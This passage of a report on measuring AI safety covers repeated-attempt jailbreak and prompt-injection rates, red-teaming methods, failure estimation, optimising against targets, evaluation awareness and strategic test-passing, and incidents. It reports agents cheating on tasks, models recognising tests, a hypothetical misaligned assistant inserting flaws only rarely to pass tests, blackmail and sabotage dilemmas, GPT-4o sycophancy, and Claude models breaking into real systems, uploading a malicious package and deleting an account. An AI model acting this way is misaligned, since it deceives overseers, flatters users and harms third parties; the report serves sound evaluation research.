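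| Test | Attempts | Share of cases with a success | Share expected if every case were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompt injection | 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompt injection | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompt injection | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| Hajra and colleagues, average of four models | 16 | 45% | 45% |
| Hajra and colleagues, average of four models | 64 | 70% | 91% |
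| Hajra and colleagues, average of four models | 1,024 | 96.5% | almost 100% |

The first few attempts produce failures on the easy prompts, so later attempts go mostly to the hard ones. If attempts succeed 1% of the time on average, 100 attempts per prompt would produce failures on 63% of prompts when every prompt is equally risky, but on only 1% when the model always fails on the same 1% of prompts and never on the rest.

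Between these extremes, the average often follows a power law. The share of prompts still unbroken after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k over all prompts, where p is each prompt's query risk. For a single prompt, this quantity shrinks exponentially. But if query risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is

∫ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1), with p running from 0 to 1

so ten times as many attempts leave about a tenth as many prompts unbroken. More generally, if the density of prompts at small risks p is proportional to p^(b−1), the unbroken share shrinks roughly as k^(−b). A small b means that many prompts have tiny risks, and the decline is slow. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues gave this explanation in 2025 for power laws that researchers had observed in repeated attempts at maths problems and jailbreaks.

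For Claude Opus 4.5, the unbroken share fell from 66% at ten attempts to 37% at 100, so b is about 0.25. If the same trend continued, about 21% would remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts. Two points can't confirm a power law, and the decline would stop early if some cases were impossible to break. Still, results at several attempt counts give a developer some idea of how much repeated attempts increase the share of cases broken, which a one-attempt score doesn't measure.

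### What Gray Swan's tracker measures

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It publishes results from 17 benchmarks, which don't all use the same unit. The score for chemical and biological misuse is the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. The score for cheating is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios.

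| Model | Chemical misuse, one attempt | Biological misuse, one attempt | Cheating, 25 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

If every attempt on GPT-6.2 Astra had the same 1.4% chance of success, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed about half the time. The true figure is probably lower because difficulty varies, but the one-attempt score isn't enough to calculate it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the tracker, says that misuse safeguards weakened under sustained pressure. The tracker's prompt-injection results allow for 15 attempts, so they aren't comparable with its misuse scores.

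Faisal reports that the cheating test's scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Repeating a variant doesn't add new kinds of task. If one task in 500 invites a particular kind of cheating, a random set of 25 tasks has about a 5% chance of including one.

Gray Swan also runs public red-teaming contests. In the one that ended on November 27, 2026, a total of 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 157,308 of their attempts (2.8%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

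Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, achieved even one break. The average participant sent more than 1,200 messages, and if every message had a 2.8% chance of success, almost everyone who sent that many would have had dozens of breaks. Many of the others probably gave up after a few messages, but differences in skill or choice of model must also matter. A developer who had hired only the other 3,329 participants would have found no failures.

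### Searching for more varied responses

Most red teaming varies the prompt, but Hajra and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and look for unusual responses to it, reasoning that ordinary sampling wastes effort on near-identical refusals. Their method, Progressive Diverse Population Sampling, starts 1,024 short partial responses. It selects a smaller set that are both likely under the model and different from one another, extends those, and repeats until 16 or 64 complete responses remain.

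With 16 final responses per request, the method found an unsafe response for 83% of requests on average, compared with 45% for ordinary sampling. With 64 responses, the figures were 96% and 70%. The method's unsafe responses were also more varied than those from ordinary sampling on most measures.

Counting only final responses makes the method look more efficient than it is, because generating the discarded ones also takes computing time. At the lengths the researchers used, generating the 16 final responses takes about as many tokens as 184 full-length ordinary responses. Ordinary sampling succeeded on 70% of requests with 64 responses and 96.5% with 1,024, so with 184 it might not be far behind the new method's 83%. The larger setting has a clearer advantage, reaching 96% with the equivalent of about 208 responses. In both settings, people or graders have far fewer responses to check.

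The 83% is a share of requests, not responses, and the method is designed to favor unusual responses without reweighting them. A request counted in the 83% could therefore have a query risk of 10% or of one in 10,000.

A red team that finds several kinds of failure also gives the developer more to correct than one that finds many examples of the same kind. Attacks succeeded 24% of the time on models trained to avoid the varied set of unsafe responses, compared with 36% on models trained to avoid the set from ordinary sampling.

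### Measuring a behaviour after finding it

Once a search has found a behaviour, the developer needs to know how common it is. Anthropic built separate tools for the two jobs. Petri explores a model for unexpected misbehaviour, and Bloom measures a behaviour that a researcher has already described. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, explain how it works:

1. One model reads the description of the behaviour and any examples, and works out what to look for.
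2. It invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out.
3. It plays the user and any tools in each scenario, and continues until the tested model shows the behaviour or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
4. A grader scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or higher. The average score reflects severity only in the sense of how clearly the model showed the behaviour. A model that strongly flatters a user about a poem could score higher than one that mildly encourages a dangerous delusion.

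Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviours, including sabotage and self-preservation, with three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour. Even if all 300 conversations were independent and none showed the behaviour, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be about 1%. Bloom is therefore useful for comparing fairly common tendencies but not for measuring one-in-a-million failures.

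To check Bloom, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to behave in ten odd ways. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the original in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the original promoted itself about as much as the altered model. The best grader's scores agreed well with human scores on 40 conversations (rank correlation 0.86).

The elicitation rate still depends on which model plays the user. For one odd trait, becoming ever more peppy, the altered and original models differed by about six points when Claude Opus 4.1 played the user and by only about one point when GPT-5 did. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true prevalence of these behaviours, and they advise reporting each result with the full configuration that produced it. The configuration helps define the reference distribution. Since the simulated user keeps pushing for the behaviour,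 a 20% elicitation rate doesn't imply that the behaviour occurs in 20% of real conversations.

### More successes without more coverage

Red teams usually report how hard they tried or how much they found, but neither measures coverage. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes an Anthropic defence against jailbreaks, reports thousands of hours of red teaming. The researchers estimated the hours from activity logs and a survey of 69 participants, who may have overstated their time. Even an exact figure would not show whether participants tried many different ideas or repeated the same few.

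*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer by counting how many of six threat categories a search triggers. But one success is enough to count a category, so a search can trigger all six and still miss most of the failure modes in each. The count also omits any category that isn't on the list.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at three universities used two automated tools to attack the same small model on 560 tasks. They then retrained a separate copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies against attacks that were not in their training data.

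| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Worst result after retraining, on 40 difficult tasks | 19 broken | 11 broken |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence. With only 40 tasks, the difference between 19 and 11 could be due to chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers attribute the pattern partly to repetition, since each tool kept rewording attacks that had already worked. Both tools checked for variety, but they compared the attacks' wording instead of the underlying approach. By the researchers' own measure, both collections soon stopped adding much that was new.

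### Estimating the failures still unseen

If tests are random draws from a stated population, failures that appeared only once indicate how much remains unseen. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next test shows a new failure mode is

s/n

where n is the number of tests and s is the number of failure modes seen exactly once. If 10,000 tests reveal 12 such modes, the estimate is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. In 10 million conversations a day, about 12,000 would show a failure of a kind that never appeared in testing.

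The reasoning takes one step. A failure mode with probability pᵢ appears exactly once in n tests with probability n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). Adding this up over all modes and dividing by n gives

Σ pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1)

which is the average total probability of the modes that n − 1 tests would miss. The sum includes modes that nobody has imagined, so the developer doesn't have to list them. However, the estimate says nothing about how many modes are missing or how severe they are.

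The clean tests have to count towards n. If the developer counts only the failures, and there are 60, the same 12 give 20%, which is the chance that the next *failure* will be of a new kind.

An estimate of 0.12% is less precise than it looks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses a Good–Turing guarantee that holds for any population, but with 10,000 tests and 95% confidence, its margin of error is about five percentage points, which is too wide to be useful here. If each unseen mode is very rare, it is reasonable to treat the count of 12 as an ordinary random count, which gives a range of about 0.06% to 0.21%.

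*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes s/n as an upper bound to guide software releases. On average it is slightly too high, because a failure mode seen once is no longer unseen, but a single estimate can easily be too low. In the paper's simulation of a program with 20 equally common bugs, s/n was at least as high as the true value in only 57% of samples of 50 reports, so a developer who wants 95% confidence has to add a margin.

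The model in the running example passed all 10,000 tests, so s and the Good–Turing estimate are both zero. The ordinary upper bound of 3 in 10,000 is more useful here. Good–Turing helps most when tests have revealed some failures and the developer wants to know whether fixing those would be enough. Even then, the estimate applies only to the model as tested, since retraining can introduce new failures.

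*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea from situations a system has never encountered to those it has encountered too few times. It applies this to sensor systems, where a machine-learning model may be unreliable in a situation it has seen only twice. A language-model developer could use the same measure to flag kinds of conversation it has tested too few times.

### Why adaptive search breaks the estimate

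Fuzzing, a standard way to test software, runs a program on many automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes. Marcel Böhme used Good–Turing estimation to estimate the residual risk when testing stops, which is the chance that one more input would have revealed a bug. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that this probability applies to inputs the fuzzer generates, not those users produce. A fuzzer might easily reach ten bugs in an obscure menu that affect fewer people than one bug on the sign-in screen.

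Many fuzzers also adapt during the search, concentrating on inputs similar to those that reached new parts of the program. Böhme and two colleagues showed in 2021 that the usual estimates of remaining risk are then much too low. The chance of finding a particular bug rises during the search, so early results understate what later inputs could find. An engineer who trusted the estimate might stop while the true risk was still far above the limit.

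The same problem is worse in red teaming. Suppose an automated tool finds 12 failure modes and then tries small variations on each. Every mode soon appears many times, so s and the estimate both fall to zero, although the tool has explored nothing new. A tool rewarded for finding new kinds of attack can instead raise s. In both cases, the 10,000 attempts are not independent draws from one population.

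A developer can avoid this by keeping a random sample separate from the search. People sort the failures from both into modes but calculate s/n from the random sample alone. The search can still reveal modes that the sample missed, and the developer can then use targeted tests or importance sampling to measure how often those modes occur.

When engineers fuzz a program, they can record which parts of it each input runs, and a bug often lies in code that no earlier input reached. This doesn't work for a language model, which runs much the same calculations for a poem as for a dangerous request, so the developer has to decide which responses count as the same kind. The estimate is low if the categories are broad, because few failure modes appear only once, and it rises as they narrow, until almost every failure counts as new.

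### What the overlap between two teams reveals

Capture–recapture estimates how many failure modes the search missed, rather than their total probability. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and then check how many in a second catch are already marked.

Suppose one red team finds 20 failure modes and another, working separately, finds 15, with ten in common. The second team found half of the first team's modes. If it found half of all modes, there must be about 30. The two teams found 25 between them, so about five are missing. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) uses a version with a small correction, the Chapman estimate:

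N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each team found and m is the overlap. For the two red teams, N is 29.5. Software engineers have used this approach since the early 1990s to estimate how many defects their inspections missed. In the first study, of 13 review sessions, nobody knew the true number of defects, so the researchers could not check their estimates.

False alarms can badly inflate the estimate. If the first team had found all 20 real modes and five of the second team's 15 were grader errors, the simple calculation would still give 30. The estimate is also too high when both teams find the same mode but give it different names, and nobody notices the match.

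Shared blind spots lower the estimate, and for AI red teams they are probably the more serious problem. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether ten AI models could find known security flaws in software. With extra context, every model found 21 of the flaws and no model found another 11. Nine of those 11 were in programs written in C, which suggests that the models struggle with the same things. The overlap between the models' findings could not have revealed the 11 flaws that all of them missed.

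Repeating a search with the same model helps less than using a different one, but it shows how much one run leaves out. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), a study of AI systems that look for software flaws, a single run found on average between about 68% and 91% of the flaws that two runs of the same model found together. If the runs were independent and equally productive, capture–recapture would imply that the two runs together missed between 1% and 23% of all the flaws. Two runs of one model have the same weaknesses, so they probably missed more than that.

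Researchers have started to use the method in work on language models. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies it to the actions of AI agents, treating several incomplete logs as the separate catches. It also cites VSAT, a system that estimates the completeness of language models' security audits of web applications. Counting the kinds of harmful behaviour that a red team missed would be harder than counting actions or software flaws, because people would first have to agree on where one kind ends and the next begins.

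### Should the worst case or the probability decide a release?

The first argument for relying on probabilities is that determined searchers almost always find a failure. Participants in Gray Swan's November contest broke even the most resistant model. A rule forbidding release after any successful attack would therefore block every model or reward developers for searching less. Some failures that red teams find would also hardly ever happen in normal use. For accidental failures, the developer can use the failure rate to estimate how many people will be affected.

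The argument for worst-case search is that attackers don't send random prompts. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, and one user makes 100 attempts to get dangerous instructions, each with a 1% chance of success. On average, these attempts add one failure per 10 million conversations, which would easily meet a one-in-a-million target. But the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The failure rate is low only because few people are attacking, and it could rise overnight if someone published a method that works.

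Much of the disagreement goes away if developers treat accidents and attacks separately. Past conversations are a reasonable guide to how often accidents will happen, because the people who meet them aren't looking for failures. For attacks, the useful probability is the chance of success for a given amount of skill and effort. Zorz reports a large gap between off-the-shelf and persistent attacks on agents trained to resist prompt injection. Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on a public set of everyday tasks. Attackers that revised their attacks over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks chosen as known weak spots. The two tests used different tasks, so persistence may not explain the whole gap, but a developer who ran only the off-the-shelf attacks would have had little warning that persistent attackers could succeed this often.

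Some failures are hard to classify as either accidents or attacks. A prompt injection harms a user who did nothing unusual, but an attacker chose the input, so replaying past conversations is little help in predicting how often it will happen. If a model hid harmful aims during testing, its failures would also resemble attacks more than accidents, since they would occur when it judged that nobody was checking.

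A worst-case search can miss failures that someone else would find. Finding nothing therefore supports a release only if the red team was at least as capable and persistent as later attackers, who may have months and can share what they learn. But if a red team can reliably get a model to give working instructions for a biological weapon, the developer has reason to delay the release, even without knowing how capable later attackers will be or how often ordinary users would ask.

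## What happens when developers optimise for the target

Sampling, forecasting and red teaming all measure a model in its current form. A developer with a target to meet also changes the model until the results are good enough, and some changes improve the results far more than they improve safety. This matters most when a release depends on the results. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie deployment decisions to risk thresholds informed by test results.

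### An investor with a percentile limit

The clearest formal case comes from finance. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) models an investor who wants as much wealth as possible by a certain date but must limit the probability of ending below a set floor. This is a limit on value-at-risk, a chosen percentile of loss. The investor can buy a payout for any market outcome, at a price that depends on the outcome.

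Suppose the investor has $100, and the next year has 100 equally likely outcomes: 90 good ones, nine poor ones and one crash. A payout of $1 costs 0.9 cents if it covers one good outcome, 1.8 cents for one poor outcome and 2.8 cents for the crash. Crash payouts cost the most because everyone needs money in a crash. The limit requires wealth of at least $90 in 99 of the 100 outcomes.

1. With no limit, an investor who values each doubling of wealth equally buys less of whatever costs more, and ends up with $111 in a good outcome, $56 in a poor one and $36 in the crash.
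2. The limit allows one outcome below $90. Guaranteeing $90 costs $1.62 for a poor outcome and $2.52 for the crash, so the investor leaves the crash uncovered.
3. Raising the nine poor outcomes to $90 costs an extra $5.58. The investor takes this money from the good outcomes and from the crash, where wealth falls to $34.

| | Good outcome | Poor outcome | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $111 | $56 | $36 |
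| Percentile limit | $104 | $90 | $34 |
| Limit on expected loss | $104 | $86 | $55 |

The last row uses the alternative that Basak and Shapiro propose, a limit on the expected loss below the floor. Each loss is weighted by the price of its outcome, so a dollar lost in the crash counts for more than a dollar lost in a poor year. This limit allows the same total weighted loss as the percentile limit produced, but the investor now keeps $55 in the crash.

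In the full model, the investor always leaves the worst outcomes uncovered, up to exactly the permitted probability, regardless of wealth or taste for risk. With realistic settings, losses in those outcomes were 1% to 10% larger under the percentile limit than with no limit. They were often two to ten times as large as under a limit on expected loss, although the two limits gave almost the same losses for cautious investors over short periods. Most of the damage therefore comes from using a percentile limit instead of a limit on expected loss.

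The result also depends on how markets move. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* adds sudden price jumps to the model and finds that the investor then moves closer to covering every outcome, which reduces the problem.

### What carries over to a developer

A developer has limited staff, computing power and time before release. If the target counts only whether a failure occurs, fixing the worst failures earns no more credit than fixing mild ones, so a developer that cares mainly about passing will fix whatever is easiest.

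Other parts of the investor model apply less well to AI developers. The investor knows every outcome and its price, whereas a developer may neglect a severe failure because it never appeared in testing. Protection against the worst outcomes is always expensive in the model's market, but severe failures of an AI system can take little work to prevent, for instance if filtering a few weapons topics takes less work than reducing everyday factual errors. The investor also has a fixed sum to spend, so more protection in one place means less in another, whereas a single improvement in training can reduce several kinds of failure at once. The model is therefore weak evidence that a percentile limit would make the worst cases worse than no limit would for AI developers. Its finding that such a limit leaves the worst cases neglected is more relevant.

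The developer's case is worse because the investor bears the uncovered losses personally, while users and bystanders bear much of the harm from a model's failures.

### Effort goes to the measured task

Severe failures don't have to be expensive to fix for a developer to neglect them. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a worker with two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. In a simple version, the worker earns a bonus b for each unit of effort on the measured task and chooses efforts t₁ and t₂ to maximise

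b × t₁ − C(t₁ + t₂)

where C is the personal cost of the total effort. Moving an hour from the second task to the first costs the worker nothing and earns b, so t₂ falls to zero. Without the bonus, a worker who doesn't mind a moderate amount of work is willing to divide the time as the employer asks. A fixed wage can therefore serve the employer better than a bonus. A familiar example is a teacher who is paid by test results and stops teaching whatever the test omits.

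The conclusion depends on the two tasks competing for effort. If work on one makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task helps both.

Suppose the developer with 10 million conversations a day has five kinds of mild failure, each affecting 0.4% of conversations and doing 1 unit of harm each time. The severe one-in-a-million failure also occurs, and does 50,000 units of harm each time. Fixing one mild kind takes 10 weeks of work, and fixing the severe failure takes 30. The team has 30 weeks, and its target is a failure rate of at most 1%.

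| Use of the 30 weeks | Failure rate | Meets the target | Harm per day | Expected shortfall at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fixed | 2% | no | 700,000 | 6.0 |
| Three mild kinds fixed | 0.8% | yes | 580,000 | 5.8 |
| Severe failure fixed | 2% | no | 200,000 | 1.0 |

The team meets its target by fixing the mild failures, which removes 120,000 units of daily harm. It could have removed 500,000 by fixing the severe failure instead, but it would have missed the target. These figures are invented, and if the severe failure did less than 12,000 times the harm of a mild one, fixing the mild failures would be the better choice.

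A conscientious team could easily make the same mistake. In 10,000 tests, fixing three mild kinds of failure reduces the expected number of failures from about 200 to 80. Fixing the severe failure leaves the count at about 200, because it had only a 1% chance of appearing in any of the tests, so the team would see no sign that its 30 weeks of work had achieved anything.

### Training on cases that look like the test

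A developer can also improve a score by training the model on examples similar to the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined how far that improvement extends. Its tests put a Claude model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time on average.

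The researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses that declined the unethical option. They then produced better responses by adding instructions about ethics during generation and removing those instructions before training, so that the model learned from examples that explained the reasons for behaving well. In a third dataset, quite different from the test, a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice.

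| Training data | Amount, in tokens | Unethical choices on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, option declined | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The models in the last two rows have the same score, but they behaved differently on a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did best overall on the audit, while training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misalignment there. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

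They report a similar pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on the test-like dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

Training data can differ from the test and still do little good. Claude rewrote each response in the advice dataset to fit Anthropic's written statement of the model's values. Without that step, the rate of unethical choices was 19%, barely better than with no added data. Distance from the test still matters, because a model that improves on cases unlike its training data has probably learned something that applies to other cases too. These results all come from one company's experiments on fairly old models, and the audit covers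 a finite list of misbehaviours.

### When the model recognises the test

A model that recognises it is being evaluated can score well without having been trained on the test. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a model's reasoning showed this awareness in 2% of cases early in one training run and 20.6% late in it. In separate work with OpenAI, training intended to make a model better aligned at least doubled its evaluation awareness. The Decoder reports that covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers removed signs of this awareness from the model's written reasoning, and fell when they added them. Some of the apparent gain from the training could therefore come from the model noticing that it was being tested.

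Tests can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared agents' decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use, when the agents ran into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose made a large one, and the correct purpose and an incorrect one moved the results in opposite directions. The gaps between tests and real use were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning.

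A test score can depend partly on whether the model has detected what the tester is looking for. If a developer keeps training until the score meets a target, the model may just get better at detecting this, without behaving differently in real use.

A small experiment on another company's models suggests that mentioning a test can sometimes change behaviour a great deal. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the line added, cheating fell from 34% to 7% in Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in the previous version, Fable 5.1. The line also hints at the objective, so the result may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

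Replaying real conversations reduces the problem, since models seldom mistake them for tests.

### Tests for a model that acts strategically

The usual statistics for tests with no failures assume that a model fails at the same rate in testing and in use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to show what happens without that assumption. In its example, a coding assistant has a 50% chance of being misaligned, meaning that its goal is to insert security flaws into the code it writes. A company runs 1,000 tests, releases the assistant only if it passes them all, and then uses it 10,000 times. An aligned assistant always passes.

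| Behaviour of a misaligned assistant | Chance that it passes | Probability of misalignment after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Inserts flaws 1% of the time, in tests and in use | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Cannot recognise tests, but chooses its rate strategically | 37% | 27% |
| Always recognises tests | 100% | 50% |

In the middle row, the assistant gains nothing unless the company releases it. With n tests and N later uses, it picks the rate p that maximises its chance of passing times the number of flaws it can then insert:

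(1 − p)ⁿ × p × N

The misaligned assistant's best choice is to insert flaws at a rate of p = 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, an assistant that passes inserts about ten flaws in 10,000 uses. Testing catches the misaligned assistant 63% of the time and makes it insert fewer flaws the rest of the time. More tests lower the flaw rate further but hardly affect the chance of passing, which stays near 37%. In the running example, a strategic model facing 10,000 tests would fail about once in 10,000 conversations. If it passed, it would cause about 1,000 failures a day.

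If a model causes harm only in response to a cue that appears in real use but never in tests, running more tests won't reveal the harm. More tests also won't help if the model causes harm of a kind that graders don't recognise.

This requires only a model that behaves as if it were strategic. Selection alone can produce such behaviour, even in a model without human-like intentions. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment with digital organisms in which researchers tried to keep replication rates low by checking them in test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly everywhere except in those episodes. A developer who keeps whichever model version scores best is also applying selection. The game is a simplification, and Kovařík and colleagues warn against taking its numbers as a guide to real systems.

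### When meeting a target makes a model safer

Targets also produce improvements. The percentile limit left the investor with $90 in nine outcomes that would otherwise have ended at $56. *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, another theoretical study, by Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, found that investors with such limits tend to make markets less volatile, as regulators intend, though with unwanted effects in some cases. In Basak and Shapiro's market model, volatility falls in good times and rises in bad ones.

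The blackmail test also led to real progress at Anthropic, because researchers used it to find a gap in the safety training and then checked whether a general remedy closed it. Kutasov and colleagues looked for the cause of the failures and concluded that Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, with very few examples of a model using tools. When they added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to that training, the model improved faster on the dilemmas, even though the tools were of no use for the tasks.

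That check works only if the test stays out of the training data. The models in these experiments had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so that training data could not have included them. Once a test is published, the training data of any new model may include it.

Even a secret test becomes less reliable when developers reuse it to choose between models. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a model, all with a true failure rate of 1%, and runs the same 1,000 tests on each. Sampling error alone will typically give the best-scoring version a measured rate of about 0.5%. If the developer picks that version and runs 1,000 new tests, the expected measured rate returns to 1%. Renewing the tests also helps them reflect what people currently ask. OpenAI notes that the ways people use AI have shifted significantly in a few years, so old conversations may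 no longer reveal current failures.

It also helps to keep one measure that nobody trains against, such as a separate audit or monitoring after release. Holmström and Milgrom's analysis supports giving this work to different people, whose pay and promotion don't depend on the main score. Developers who use the audit to choose between training methods will still put some optimisation pressure on it. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, AI agents propose fixes for ten alignment failures, and Anthropic cautions that audit scores are only proxies for misalignment in real use. Such agents can try many more fixes than a human team, so a fixed audit will become unreliable sooner.

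Hiding and renewing tests makes a score harder to inflate, but it does not reduce the lowest failure rate the tests can detect. A team judged on the results therefore still has little reason to work on a one-in-a-million failure.

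## Who chooses which behaviours are tested and reported

The company that chooses a safety test usually employs the team being judged on it. Developers make most of the decisions that determine what a sampled evaluation can find, and they also decide which results to publish.

| Choice | Who usually decides | What influences the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | The developer or a benchmark's organisers | Publicity and liability favor well-known dangers such as weapons |
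| Prompts | The developer, contractors or a benchmark's organisers | Cost favors prompts that are easy to write and grade |
| Languages | The same people | Each language needs its own prompts and graders, so cost favors English |
| Length of interaction | The developer | Cost favors short exchanges |
| Number of attempts | The developer | Cost favors one attempt, which also gives a better-looking score |
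| Model version | The developer | Competition favors the version that users like most |
| Time allowed | Whoever sets the release date | Competition favors less time |
| What to publish | The developer, above any legal minimum | Publicity favors good results, and liability favors vague promises |

Developers sometimes publish unfavourable results despite these pressures. Anthropic, for example, published Claude Opus 4.5's prompt-injection results for 100 attempts as well as for one, although the model looked much worse at 100.

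Several of the choices, including how many runs to do and how long each should last, draw on the same limited resources. The cybersecurity tests in which Claude models broke into real systems, described below, each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A developer who wanted 10,000 runs of that length and could do 1,000 at a time would need about 4 to 14 days. With a release date approaching, the developer would be tempted to do fewer or shorter runs.

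### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through review.

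The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Results on the standard tests, in areas such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a release focused on malicious users and on high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. No release test tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made their work part of the release process.

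Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed this against good test results and users' approval, and released the update. It later called that decision "the wrong call". The release finished on a Friday, and by Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

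The tests didn't score the behaviour, so more tests of the same kind would not have helped. It showed up within two days of use, so it was not too rare for them to detect. The user trial was misleading because it measured approval, and people often approve of flattery. Thumbs-up ratings, which had probably helped cause the problem, were also among the measures OpenAI used to check the result.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the metrics look good. The last change is the most useful for unknown failures, because it lets a tester stop a release over a problem nobody has a test for. But OpenAI gives no scores in its explanation, so outsiders can't judge how strong the original warnings were.

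### Models that broke into real systems during tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. The models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard for such tests.

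| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. |
| An internal research model | It broke into a third party's system and stopped when it realised that the system was real. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four separate runs, it attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target. In one run it deleted a user account. |
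| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to give up. The command for ending the task didn't work, and it broke into a third party's system. |

Anthropic blames two faults that it had previously described in milder forms. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its next action, and the other is recklessness in pursuit of a task. Anthropic's tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and had no solution within the permitted scope. Anthropic has since added one and is adapting its tests to include tasks that run for thousands of turns. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model found the real company after more than 1,800 actions, so a test that stopped at 1,000 actions would have ended before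 the attack.

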